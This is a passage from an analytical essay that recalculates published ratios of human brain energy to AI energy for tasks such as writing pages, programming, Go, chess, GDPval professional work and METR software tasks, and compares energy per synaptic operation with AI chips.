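Nine months later, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) compared energy directly in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. Their page had 500 words, which takes an hour and 40 minutes to write at Twain's speed. An average American's household electricity use over that time is about 850 Wh. For the model, Meta's Llama-3-70B, they took a measurement of 8 Wh for the chips to generate a little over 350 tokens and raised it to 10 Wh for a longer text. Adding the rest of the server and the data-centre overhead brought it to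 19.5 Wh. Dividing 850 by 19.5 gives their published ratio of 44.

The 850 Wh runs the writer's fridge, lights and air conditioning, and none of it powers the writing. The ratio therefore depends on how much electricity the writer's household uses. Indian households use 349 kWh per person a year, compared with 4,437 kWh in the United States. The study's ratio for an Indian writer drops to 3.4 as a result, even though that writer takes just as long over the same page and has a brain that uses just as much energy.

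Ren and colleagues defend their method by arguing that environmental accounting should work like wages, which pay for a share of an employee's whole life rather than the calories spent typing. This is a fair argument for counting a commute or a heated office, but a weak one for counting household electricity use, which hardly changes when an AI writes the page.

If we count only the energy used by the writer's brain, an hour and 40 minutes of writing takes 33 Wh, and the ratio of human energy use to Llama-3-70B's falls from 44 to only 1.7.

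But the figure for Llama is far too high for a busy service. Before data-centre overhead it was 17 Wh for about 667 tokens, or 92 joules per token. Epoch AI's eight-chip server draws 7,100 watts, so it would use that much per token only if it produced 77 tokens a second. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 a second for GPT-4o. A server as slow as 77 is probably handling just a few requests at a time. At 0.8 Wh per 1,000 tokens, the page takes 0.53 Wh and the ratio is 62. The ratio is 83 at 0.6 Wh per 1,000 tokens and 50 at 1.0 Wh.

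The published calculation overstated the human's energy by a factor of 25 and the model's by a factor of 37. These errors nearly cancelled, so the resulting ratio of 44 was about right.

The ratio also depends on how fast the person writes. The Communications of the ACM article lists the daily output of three novelists: about 500 words for Ernest Hemingway, 2,000 for Stephen King and 10,000 for Michael Crichton. Over an eight-hour day, a 500-word page would take 160 Wh of brain energy for Hemingway, 40 Wh for King and 8 Wh for Crichton, or about 300, 75 and 15 times the 0.53 Wh for an AI-generated page. Someone who knows exactly what to say in a routine memo and types it at 40 words a minute would use about 4 Wh per page, 8 times as much as the AI. I can't find a plausible writing speed at which a person uses less energy than a chatbot does for an ordinary answer of the same length.

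The harder problem is quality, which Ren and colleagues state they didn't compare. Their highest ratio, 3,500, came from Gemma-2B, a model small enough to run on a phone, which used 0.24 Wh per page. Without a quality standard, the smallest model would always come out as the most efficient, even if its page were unusable.

Suppose the AI's page is usable after a person spends 15 minutes reading and correcting it. That person's brain uses 5 Wh, nearly ten times as much as the model, and the ratio falls from 62 to 6. However little energy the model uses, the ratio can't exceed the time it takes to write the page divided by the time it takes to check it, which is 6.7 in this example. A page that takes as long to fix as to write therefore saves no energy. Making the page more reliable, so that it needs less checking, would improve the ratio much more than making chips more efficient.

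Tomlinson and colleagues made a similar comparison for pictures. They estimated that an illustration takes 3.2 hours by dividing the average price of an illustration project, $200, by an illustrator's average hourly rate of $62.50. A brain uses 64 Wh in that time. For the image generator Midjourney, they took the upper end of its chief executive's rough guess at the number of operations per image, which is equivalent to 40 seconds on one 400-watt chip, or 4.5 Wh. They reported that the illustrator emits 2,900 times as much carbon dioxide per image as Midjourney, but the illustrator's brain alone uses only 14 times as much energy.

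Bahi's middle estimate for one image today is 1.2 Wh, which raises the ratio to 53, with a range from 5 to 100. The estimate of the illustrator's time is weak because it was inferred from prices, not measured. People also tend to generate many images and discard most of them, and generating 53 would use as much energy as the illustrator's brain.

### Programming problems

Contest programming avoids disputes about quality because an automatic judge tests each program and accepts or rejects it. It has also produced the best-known result favoring human programmers. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026), a paper about a type of software diagram, cites its author's earlier research as showing that language models probably emit about ten times as much carbon dioxide as manual programming on comparable tasks.

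That 2025 study used 12 problems from Codeforces, a contest website whose public records show how much effort programmers put in. It found that GPT-4's carbon footprint was about 33 times the human programmers'. For the humans, it counted 4 watts for a laptop but left out the energy used by the brain. It counted 11 Wh for each GPT-4 query, with 8.8 Wh for a share of the model's training and 2.2 Wh for running it. On those assumptions, one query uses as much energy as a programmer's laptop does in two and three quarter hours.

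The published ratio implies that people took about five minutes for each GPT-4 query, because one thirty-third of 11 Wh is 0.33 Wh, which a 4-watt laptop uses in five minutes. The ratio per query is the same whether GPT-4 needed one query for a problem or several. This table repeats the calculation for those five minutes, adding 20 watts wherever a person is working.

| What counts | Person | GPT-4 | Energy ratio |
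|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop against running and training, as published | 0.33 Wh | 11 Wh | 0.03 |
| With the programmer's brain added | 2.0 Wh | 11 Wh | 0.18 |
| With training left out as well | 2.0 Wh | 2.2 Wh | 0.9 |
| With a minute of someone's time to prompt GPT-4 and submit its program | 2.0 Wh | 2.6 Wh | 0.8 |
| Whole brain against running the model, with no laptops | 1.7 Wh | 2.2 Wh | 0.8 |

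Counting the brain and leaving out training removes almost all of the gap. Both changes are fair. The comparison left out the programmer's education, so it should also leave out the model's training. The training energy assigned to each answer was also very high, about 80 times the 0.11 Wh per answer for a model like GPT-5 that handles a billion messages a day. GPT-4 had fewer users, but the figure depends heavily on how many queries the researchers assumed, and the 2026 paper itself says that current tools for estimating training energy per answer are very limited.

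The laptop figure is just as uncertain, since Tomlinson and colleagues assumed 75 watts, nearly 19 times as much. With a 75-watt laptop and the programmer's brain both counted, five minutes of programming takes 7.9 Wh, and GPT-4 uses 0.7 times as much energy even with all of its training included.

The result also concerns GPT-4, which failed on some of the Codeforces problems and which newer models have far surpassed. In September 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, according to Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). They solved 11 on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The best human team solved 11 problems.

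OpenAI didn't publish the energy its models used, so nobody outside the company can say whether they used less than the students. The three students on the winning team worked for five hours, and their brains used 300 Wh, or 27 Wh per problem solved. Bahi's middle estimate for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, so six such answers per problem would use about the same energy. OpenAI combined several models and chose which answers to submit, and may well have generated far more than six.

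A reasoning model's 4.7 Wh answer uses as much energy as a brain does in 14 minutes, so a model that solves an everyday problem at the first attempt uses less energy than a programmer who needs longer than that. Bahi's full range for a reasoning answer, 1.1 to 34 Wh, puts the threshold anywhere between 3 minutes and an hour and 42 minutes. A five-minute Codeforces problem probably doesn't need a reasoning model, and an ordinary 0.34 Wh answer that passes the judge would use a fifth of the energy of the programmer's brain.

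### Games

The largest gap commonly cited between the power use of an AI system and a brain comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A week later, Mattheij estimated in *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* that AlphaGo drew about 1 megawatt, 50,000 times as much as Lee's brain.

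That estimate doesn't match its own arithmetic. Mattheij allowed 200 watts for each of 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics chips (GPUs), which comes to 0.44 megawatts. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* traces those chip counts to The Economist and also mentions that Google used its own specialised chips, called TPUs, in the match.

A lower estimate, 300 kilowatts, has a similar weakness. Malik (2018), in *ai needs power lots of it*, repeats it from Kaushik Roy of Purdue University. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* reports 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, a count taken from DeepMind's paper on an earlier version of the system. At 200 watts each, these would draw 276 kilowatts, which may be the source of the 300-kilowatt estimate.

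But 200 watts per CPU is almost certainly too high. Business Insider reports that the full system had about 25 times as many CPUs as the version that ran on a single computer. That computer would then have had about 48 CPUs, so DeepMind must have been counting processor cores, many of which fit on one chip. A server core of that period drew roughly 10 watts.

DeepMind later published a chart, in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), showing the version that beat Lee running on 48 TPUs rated at about 10 kilowatts in total. Scientific American also gives 48 TPUs. The previous version, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, used 176 GPUs rated at 40 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*. These ratings are the chips' limits and leave out the CPUs. If the Lee version also used about 1,200 CPU cores at 10 watts each,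 the total was around 22 kilowatts, roughly 1,100 times the power of Lee's brain. On that estimate, the "tens of thousands of watts" in the NIST post about brain-inspired computing is about right, and 1 megawatt is about 45 times too high.

The first game lasted about three and a half hours. Lee's brain used 70 Wh in that time and AlphaGo used about 77,000 Wh, if its chips were busy throughout, so the ratio of the brain's energy use to AlphaGo's was 0.0009.

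The gap closed quickly. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, ran on four TPUs, probably drawing around a kilowatt, and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves, another to predict the winner, and fast random games to help judge positions. Zero used a single network for both jobs and dropped the random games.

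Chess went through the same change earlier. Roy estimates that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew 15 kilowatts. Mattheij writes that by 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program running on a mobile phone, played as well as Deep Blue while examining only a small fraction as many positions.

Stockfish, a free chess program, now plays far better than any human even when it runs on an ordinary phone. A phone working hard draws about 5 watts, so running Stockfish throughout a four-hour game would use 20 Wh, a quarter of the 80 Wh used by the player's brain. With only one second per move for 60 moves, Stockfish would almost certainly still beat the world champion, and the phone would use less than 0.1 Wh, about a thousandth as much as the player's brain.

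Mattheij asked how long it would take for a computer to beat the human Go champion on no more power than the human uses. KataGo, a free Go program that taught itself in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, is stronger than professional players on a home computer with one gaming graphics card. Such a computer draws perhaps 400 watts, so it still needs more power than a human, but it can already win using less energy. At one second a move for 100 moves, KataGo would use 11 Wh against the 70 Wh of Lee's brain in that first game, a brain-to-computer ratio of about 6. If it used the whole three and a half hours, the ratio would be 0.05. Power comparisons suit games badly once the machine is much the stronger player, because they ignore the time it saves by playing in two minutes, which a human champion can't do at full strength.

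### Short tasks on one basis

This table sets the published ratios beside the reworked ones. The third column compares the energy used by the whole brain with the energy used to run the AI in the original comparison, and the last column uses current systems. None of the reworked figures includes training.

| Task | Ratio as published | Brain against the AI of the time | Brain against current AI |
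|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking a word | Above 1 | 10 (open models) | 1.6 |
| Writing a 250-word page | 1,100 (carbon) | 18 | 62 |
| Writing a 500-word page | 44 | 1.7 | 62 |
| The same 500-word page, with 15 minutes of human checking | None | 1.4 | 6 |
| Drawing an illustration | 2,900 (carbon) | 14 | 53 |
| Solving a contest programming problem | 0.03 (carbon) | 0.8 | 2 if it takes a person 30 minutes |
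| Playing Go | 0.00002 (power) | 0.0009 | 6 |
| Playing chess | None | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The programming row is based on a reasoning model's answer that uses 4.7 Wh and is right the first time. The page rows are based on an ordinary answer, but many people now use reasoning models for writing too. If the 500-word page takes 4.7 Wh, its ratio drops from 62 to 7, and adding 15 minutes of checking lowers it to 3.4.

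## Comparisons on work that takes people hours

A chatbot writes a page using a small fraction of the energy a writer's brain would. The gap is much smaller on jobs that take a professional most of a day, because an agent reprocesses its growing conversation at every step and fails often enough that someone has to check its work carefully.

### How GDPval timed and graded professional work

The best-documented set of long tasks is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the work a professional produced for it. In one, an audio technician has to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor speaker labelled.

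The professionals reported how long each task takes in practice, and reviewers from the same occupation checked those times and corrected errors. Nobody timed the work, so people may have misjudged how long it takes. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public average 404 minutes, in which a brain uses 135 Wh. But an appendix to the same paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for these tasks and a median of 5, with a range from half an hour to 100 hours. A brain uses 190 Wh in 9.5 hours and 100 Wh in 5, so 135 Wh could be off by as much as 40%.

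To judge quality, experts in the occupation read the request, looked at two or more unlabelled pieces of work and ranked them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 39%. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, the later GPT-5.2 reached 70.9%.

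Newer models are stronger still, but their scores are harder to use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 tasks and calculates Elo ratings from head-to-head results. In the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. These ratings rank models against each other, so they don't show how often a professional would have done better.

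GDPval also gives the model an advantage it wouldn't have in most offices, because each request spells out what the professional wants. When OpenAI's researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Anand's estimate of rough parity

The blogger Anand compared the brain's 135 Wh with the 50 to 500 Wh used by an agent that processes 75,000 to 600,000 tokens, and concluded that the two are within a factor of three of each other. The agent takes about 4.5 minutes, which matches the GDPval paper's finding that GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professionals.

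Anand's upper figure of 500 Wh is much too high for 600,000 tokens. Couch's median coding session had almost the same number of tokens, 592,439, and he estimated that it used 41 Wh. Anand's figure works out to 833 Wh per million tokens, 12 times Couch's 69. That rate is about right for output, but most of an agent's tokens are cached reads. Even if all 600,000 were fresh input, they would use only about 190 to 230 Wh.

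The timing supports the same conclusion. Using 500 Wh in 4.5 minutes takes about 6,700 watts, nearly the full draw of the eight-chip server in Epoch AI's estimate. One agent would have to use almost all of a machine that normally serves many users.

With Couch's energy factors, a 600,000-token run uses about 41 Wh and the energy ratio is 3.3. The 75,000-token run needs a separate calculation because new text makes up a larger share of a short run. If 45,000 of its tokens are cached reads, 25,000 are new input and 5,000 are output, it uses 14 Wh with Bistline and colleagues' energy factors and 24 Wh with Couch's, so the ratio is between 6 and 10.

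But Anand's token counts are too low for the models that now do this work well. In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks, or 727,000 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reported 280 million for Sonnet 4.6, or 1.27 million per task. At 69 Wh per million tokens, Opus used 50 Wh per task and Sonnet used 88 Wh.

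Even these figures may be too low, because an agent preparing a presentation probably writes a larger share of the tokens it processes than one fixing code does. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per task across a mix of benchmarks. If Opus 4.6 wrote that many on a GDPval task, took in another 60,000 tokens of new text and reread the rest, it used between 66 and 107 Wh.

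| Agent on a GDPval task | Tokens | Agent energy | Energy ratio against a 135 Wh brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's low estimate | 75,000 | 50 Wh | 2.7 |
| Anand's high estimate | 600,000 | 500 Wh | 0.27 |
| Low estimate with cached reads priced separately | 75,000 | 14 to 24 Wh | 6 to 10 |
| High estimate with cached reads priced separately | 600,000 | 41 Wh | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.6, same mix of tokens as Couch's coding | 727,000 | 50 Wh | 2.7 |
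| Opus 4.6, writing 27,000 tokens | 727,000 | 66 to 107 Wh | 1.3 to 2.0 |

Anand overestimated the energy per token and underestimated the number of tokens, and the two errors partly cancel. The best estimate is that the professional's brain used between 1.3 and 2.7 times as much energy as a strong model in early 2026. That still assumes every attempt succeeds and nobody checks the results.

### Adding failures and checking

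Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work the first time they saw a task, which amounts to 36 Wh of brain energy. They also calculated the speedup when a professional tries the model once, checks the result, and does the work alone if it isn't good enough. With GPT-5, this approach was only 1.12 times as fast as working alone, compared with 90 times as fast when nobody checks the result.

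The same calculation works for energy:

- Model: *E* Wh
- Checking: 36 Wh
- Doing the work after a failure: 61% × 135 = 82 Wh

The total is 118 Wh plus *E*, so trying GPT-5 first saves energy only if GPT-5 uses less than about 16 Wh per task. It probably used more. The paper's cost figures imply that GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, which is 57 Wh at Couch's 75 Wh per dollar. Couch worked out that factor for an Anthropic model, so it may not apply well to GPT-5. If it does, trying GPT-5 first saved the professional some time but used 30% more energy than working alone, for a ratio of 0.77.

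If the professional keeps asking GPT-5 until it produces something good enough, the paper's formula gives a speed-up of 1.39. But each good result then takes 2.6 attempts and 2.6 checks, which use about 240 Wh, and the ratio falls to 0.56.

With a better model, the ratio is close to 1. Suppose a model succeeds 70.9% of the time, as GPT-5.2 did, and uses 50 to 107 Wh, as Opus 4.6 may have. Combining their figures is reasonable because Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 in about 70% of Artificial Analysis's comparisons. Checking takes 36 Wh and doing the failed tasks by hand takes 39 Wh, so the total is 125 to 182 Wh and the ratio is between 0.7 and 1.1.

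The ratio depends as much on the pass mark as on the model. OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine the GPT-5 work that had been judged worse than a professional's, and they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable but weaker. If a business accepts any usable work, GPT-5 passes about 82% of the time instead of 39%, and its ratio rises from 0.77 to about 1.15.

These calculations also assume that the professional's own work is perfect and needs no review, which favors the person. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their figures leave out the cost of a catastrophic mistake.

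### OpenAI's own research tasks

Unlike GDPval tasks, research seldom comes with complete instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish real research tasks inside the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

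OpenAI hasn't published the energy these agents used, but the success rates limit how much they could use and still save energy. As with GDPval, someone checks every result and the researcher redoes the failures. The table uses the middle of each band, three hours and six hours, and assumes that checking takes 27% as long as the task, as it did for GDPval.

| Task | Month | Success rate | Brain energy that successes save | Brain energy for checking | Most the agent can use and still save energy |
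|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | March | 23% | 14 Wh | 16 Wh | None |
| 3 hours | October | 46% | 28 Wh | 16 Wh | 11 Wh |
| 6 hours | March | 13% | 16 Wh | 32 Wh | None |
| 6 hours | October | 35% | 42 Wh | 32 Wh | 10 Wh |

On these assumptions, no agent could have saved energy in March, because checking its work took more brain energy than its successes saved. By October an agent could have saved energy, but only if it used little itself. If an agent uses 41 Wh on a three-hour task, as in Couch's median session, the whole route takes 90 Wh, compared with the researcher's 60 Wh, a ratio of 0.67. At Bahi's 150 Wh for a delegated coding task, the ratio is 0.3.

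The estimate of checking time is the least well supported input. If automatic tests can check the result, the agent could use up to 28 Wh on the three-hour task and 42 Wh on the six-hour one. A failed run can also leave useful code, so the researcher may not have to start from scratch.

Choosing tasks well helps too. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. On a three-hour task, an agent that succeeds 79% of the time could use up to 31 Wh before it stopped saving energy, while one that succeeds 25% of the time couldn't save any. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the improvement since March may not be entirely due to better agents.

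### METR's timed software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the most widely cited measurements of how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks, then gave the tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, this was about 110 minutes.

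A brain uses 37 Wh in 110 minutes. If a model succeeds on half its attempts and automatic tests check the results, it needs two attempts per success on average, so o3 would have needed less than 18 Wh per attempt to use less energy than the brain. We can't tell from its time horizon whether it did. METR (2026) points out that the time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how many tokens an agent may use. A model could get a longer horizon by using far more energy.

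*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which METR estimated the human times. An error in an estimated time causes a proportional error in the brain's energy, so energy ratios for the longest tasks are less certain than those for tasks that people were timed completing.

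Success on benchmarks also doesn't carry over fully to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that models inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Using a benchmark's success rate to calculate energy per success on real work would make AI look much more efficient than it is.

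METR's July note does give costs for one long task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Two frequent contributors told METR that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or 320 Wh of brain energy. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents attempting the same task and looked for the budget at which a person would have made as much progress for the same money. That budget ranged from nothing to about $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made some.

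Most of the energy in those runs probably went to experiments rather than to the models' reasoning. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money paid for experiments on four servers of H100 chips. If $2,400 of a $3,000 budget went to experiments at $2 per chip-hour, it bought 1,200 chip-hours, which would use about 1,300 kWh. A person paid $150 an hour works 20 hours for $3,000, and their brain uses 0.4 kWh in that time.

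This comparison doesn't give an energy ratio of 0.0003, because human contributors run experiments too, and METR's human figure covers only their labour. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful. The example does show that in experimental work the energy ratio depends mainly on how many experiments each side needs to reach the same result. A researcher who thinks for an extra day before running any experiments might save more electricity than an efficient model would.

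### Puzzles that people solve quickly

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes puzzles that are easy for most people and used to be hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out from a few examples the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a newsletter article from early 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 69.2% of the puzzles. A version of GPT-5.2 that repeatedly refined its answers solved 72.9%, at about 11 times the cost per puzzle. If energy is proportional to cost, the GPT-5.2 version used about 10 times as much energy per solved puzzle as Opus 4.6.

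These puzzles favor the brain because people solve them quickly. In three minutes, a person's brain uses 1 Wh. At 0.8 Wh per 1,000 tokens, a model can write only about 1,250 tokens with that much energy, and reasoning models usually write several thousand. A typical reasoning answer uses 3.91 Wh, so the ratio of brain to model energy would be 0.26 even if the answer were correct.

AI systems now succeed nearly as often as people on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, in which the solver has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels. That baseline counts moves, so a model that thinks for thousands of tokens before each move could beat it and still use more energy than a person.

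### A heavy user's day

Some people now run agents for most of the working day. Hausfather's Claude Code use averaged 3.0 kWh a day over eight weeks, including weekends. A brain uses 160 Wh in eight hours, which suggests that his agents used 19 times as much energy as his brain. If he worked only on weekdays, his agents used about 4.2 kWh per working day, or 27 times as much.

Neither number is an energy ratio for the same work, because Hausfather was working too, deciding what to ask for and reading what came back. The energy for a day's results is therefore the agents' 3,000 Wh plus his brain's 160 Wh. Whether his brain alone would have used less depends on how long he would have taken to produce the same results. The energy use would be equal if he got about 20 times as much done with the agents as without them (3,160 ÷ 160). For Couch, whose agents used 1.3 kWh on a median day, it would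 be equal at about 9 times as much.

Published estimates of productivity gains are much smaller. METR's July note cites two reports in which AI researchers estimated that they get around two and four times as much done with AI, respectively, and both reports urge caution about the numbers. If Hausfather got four times as much done, he would have needed 640 Wh of brain energy to do it alone, and the ratio would be 0.2. Other people's estimates may not apply to him, though. On his heaviest day, several agents at once used 11 kWh to work through a large geographical data set, which might have taken him weeks by hand.

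In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

A brain uses 72 Wh in the 3.6 hours they saved, so switching to the newer model would save energy only if it used less than 72 Wh more than the older one over the whole task. Hausfather's agents used 72 Wh in about 12 minutes, if his daily average is spread over eight hours. The experiment can't show how much AI saves overall because it compared two models and had no group working without AI.

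### Whether longer tasks favour the person

Brain energy grows in proportion to time, but an agent's energy can grow faster because of rereading. If a conversation starts with *c* tokens and grows by *d* tokens at each step, the model processes about

total tokens = *c* × *n* + *d* × *n*² ÷ 2

after *n* steps. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it dominates in long runs.

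The table applies Couch's energy factors to the earlier example of a conversation that starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 400 at each step. The model writes 100 of those 400 tokens, and the other 300 are results from tools. The last column assumes that the person's time grows in proportion to the agent's steps.

| Steps | Length of conversation at the end | Tokens processed | Agent energy | Energy per step | Energy ratio compared with the 24-step run |
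|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30,000 | 0.6 million | 41 Wh | 1.7 Wh | 1 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 4 million | 200 Wh | 2.0 Wh | 0.86 |
| 240 | 116,000 | 16 million | 730 Wh | 3.0 Wh | 0.57 |
| 400 | 180,000 | 40 million | 1,700 Wh | 4.3 Wh | 0.40 |

A run with 17 times as many steps uses 41 times as much energy, so the ratio falls to 0.4 of its starting value. This loss is smaller than most of the differences between published comparisons.

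The effect is bigger in logs from real users. Couch's median session averaged about 25,000 tokens and 1.7 Wh per request. Hausfather's 14,000 requests averaged about 230,000 tokens and about 12 Wh each, seven times as much energy. A brain uses 1.7 Wh in five minutes and 12 Wh in 36 minutes, so each of Hausfather's requests had to save far more work than one of Couch's to be worth its energy. They used different models for different jobs, so conversation length explains only part of the difference.

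Developers can limit the growth by having an agent replace old text with a short summary, or hand parts of the job to other agents that each start with a short conversation. Ten separate 24-step runs would use about 410 Wh, while one 240-step run uses 730 Wh. With perfect summaries, energy would grow only in proportion to length and the ratio wouldn't fall. But an agent that drops a detail may have to find it again, which takes more steps.

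Newer models also differ in how many steps they take. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fewer turns should mean much less rereading, though Astra's rating on these tasks was about 45 points lower than Sol's. By contrast, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 used more energy than Sonnet 4.5 but did the same tasks better. Tokens per GDPval task rose almost fivefold, from about 260,000 to 1.27 million, and Artificial Analysis estimated that the newer model would win more than 85% of comparisons with the older one.

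Longer work also tends to involve more writing. Another Artificial Analysis benchmark, AA-Briefcase, consists of tasks within simulated projects that last several weeks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of about 139,000 output tokens per task for Claude Fable 5 and estimated that each task would take it 28.5 minutes. At 0.8 to 1.95 Wh per 1,000 tokens, the writing alone uses 110 to 270 Wh, about as much as a brain uses in 6 to 14 hours. Artificial Analysis hasn't published how long people take on these tasks, so we can't yet calculate an energy ratio.

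Longer tasks also favour the person because agents fail them more often. In the GDPval tests, models' win rate against professionals was highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. At OpenAI in October, the success rate was 46% on the shorter tasks and 35% on the longer ones, so each success took about 2.2 attempts on the shorter tasks and 2.9 on the longer ones.

These effects multiply. Suppose doubling the length of a task also doubles the agent's steps, from 100 to 200. By the method in the table, the energy per attempt rises 2.7 times, and the lower success rate brings the rise in energy per success to 3.6 times. The brain's energy use only doubles, so the ratio falls to about 0.56 of what it was, before counting any checking.

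METR's work on spending similarly found that agents tend to beat people when the budget is small and fall behind when it is large, because agents find the easy improvements and then stop making progress, while a person who continues for another week still finds more. METR expects this to change as models improve. In OpenAI's results, success on the longer tasks almost tripled in seven months, so the change can happen quickly.

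Bai and colleagues found that how long a task takes a person is a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent uses, so these comparisons may not hold for every task. Some tasks that take a person a week, such as changing the same line in thousands of files, need very few tokens if the agent writes a short program to do the work. The ratio for such a task could be in the hundreds.

### Tasks that only one side can do

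An energy ratio between a person and a model is meaningful only if both succeed at the task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In METR's November update, researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

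If an agent fails every attempt at a task, its energy per success is infinite, so a researcher can't say how many times more efficient the person was and can only report a limit. If an agent uses 2,000 Wh on 20 failed attempts at a task that takes a person 100 Wh, its success rate is probably below about 14%. At 100 Wh per attempt, each success would then take at least 700 Wh, and the ratio of the person's energy to the agent's would be below about 0.14.

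The same problem arises when only the machine can do the job. No chess player can match Stockfish, however long they think, so the ratio has no numerator for a game at Stockfish's level. Researchers can sometimes find a lower limit here too. If 50 people each spend 2,000 hours on a problem without solving it, their brains have used 2 MWh, and a human solution would probably take at least that much. If an AI system then solves it with 100 kWh, the ratio is probably at least 20.

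If a client needs a seven-hour report in an hour, one person can't deliver it, though several people working together might. The fair comparison is then between the AI and the whole team, including the time they spend coordinating. The team may well use more than the 135 Wh one person would have needed.

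## Energy per operation in brains and chips

Some researchers compare brains and AI systems without choosing a task, by estimating how many operations a brain performs each second and how much power a chip would need to match that rate. The comparison between the brain and the Frontier supercomputer uses this method. Its results vary far more than those from timing people on particular jobs, though it looks more general. Researchers can often estimate a person's time and a model's tokens to within a factor of a few, but nobody can count the brain's operations, and estimates of them differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

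### Counting signals at synapses

Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation each time a signal crosses a synapse. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses passes the signal on with its own strength, much as an AI chip multiplies an input by a model parameter and adds the result to a running total.

The brain has between 0.1 and 1 quadrillion synapses, and a neuron fires about 0.7 times a second on average. So:

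- 0.7 × 0.1 to 1 quadrillion = 70 to 700 trillion synaptic operations per second
- 70 to 700 trillion ÷ 20 W = 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp compared this with a survey of 170 AI chips and systems. Most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use low-precision numbers approach or exceed that. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (binary digits) or round it to 8 or 4, and multiplying shorter numbers takes less energy.

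At 16 bits, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at up to 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per joule. The GB300, which Wickham used to estimate the energy of AI use in 2026, draws about 1,400 watts. Nvidia rates it at about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or 11 trillion per joule, which is within the brain's range. At 16 bits it performs only about 1.8 trillion per joule, so most of the improvement over the H100 came from using lower precision. Four bits is a fair precision for this comparison because the strength of a synapse holds about 4.7 bits of information.

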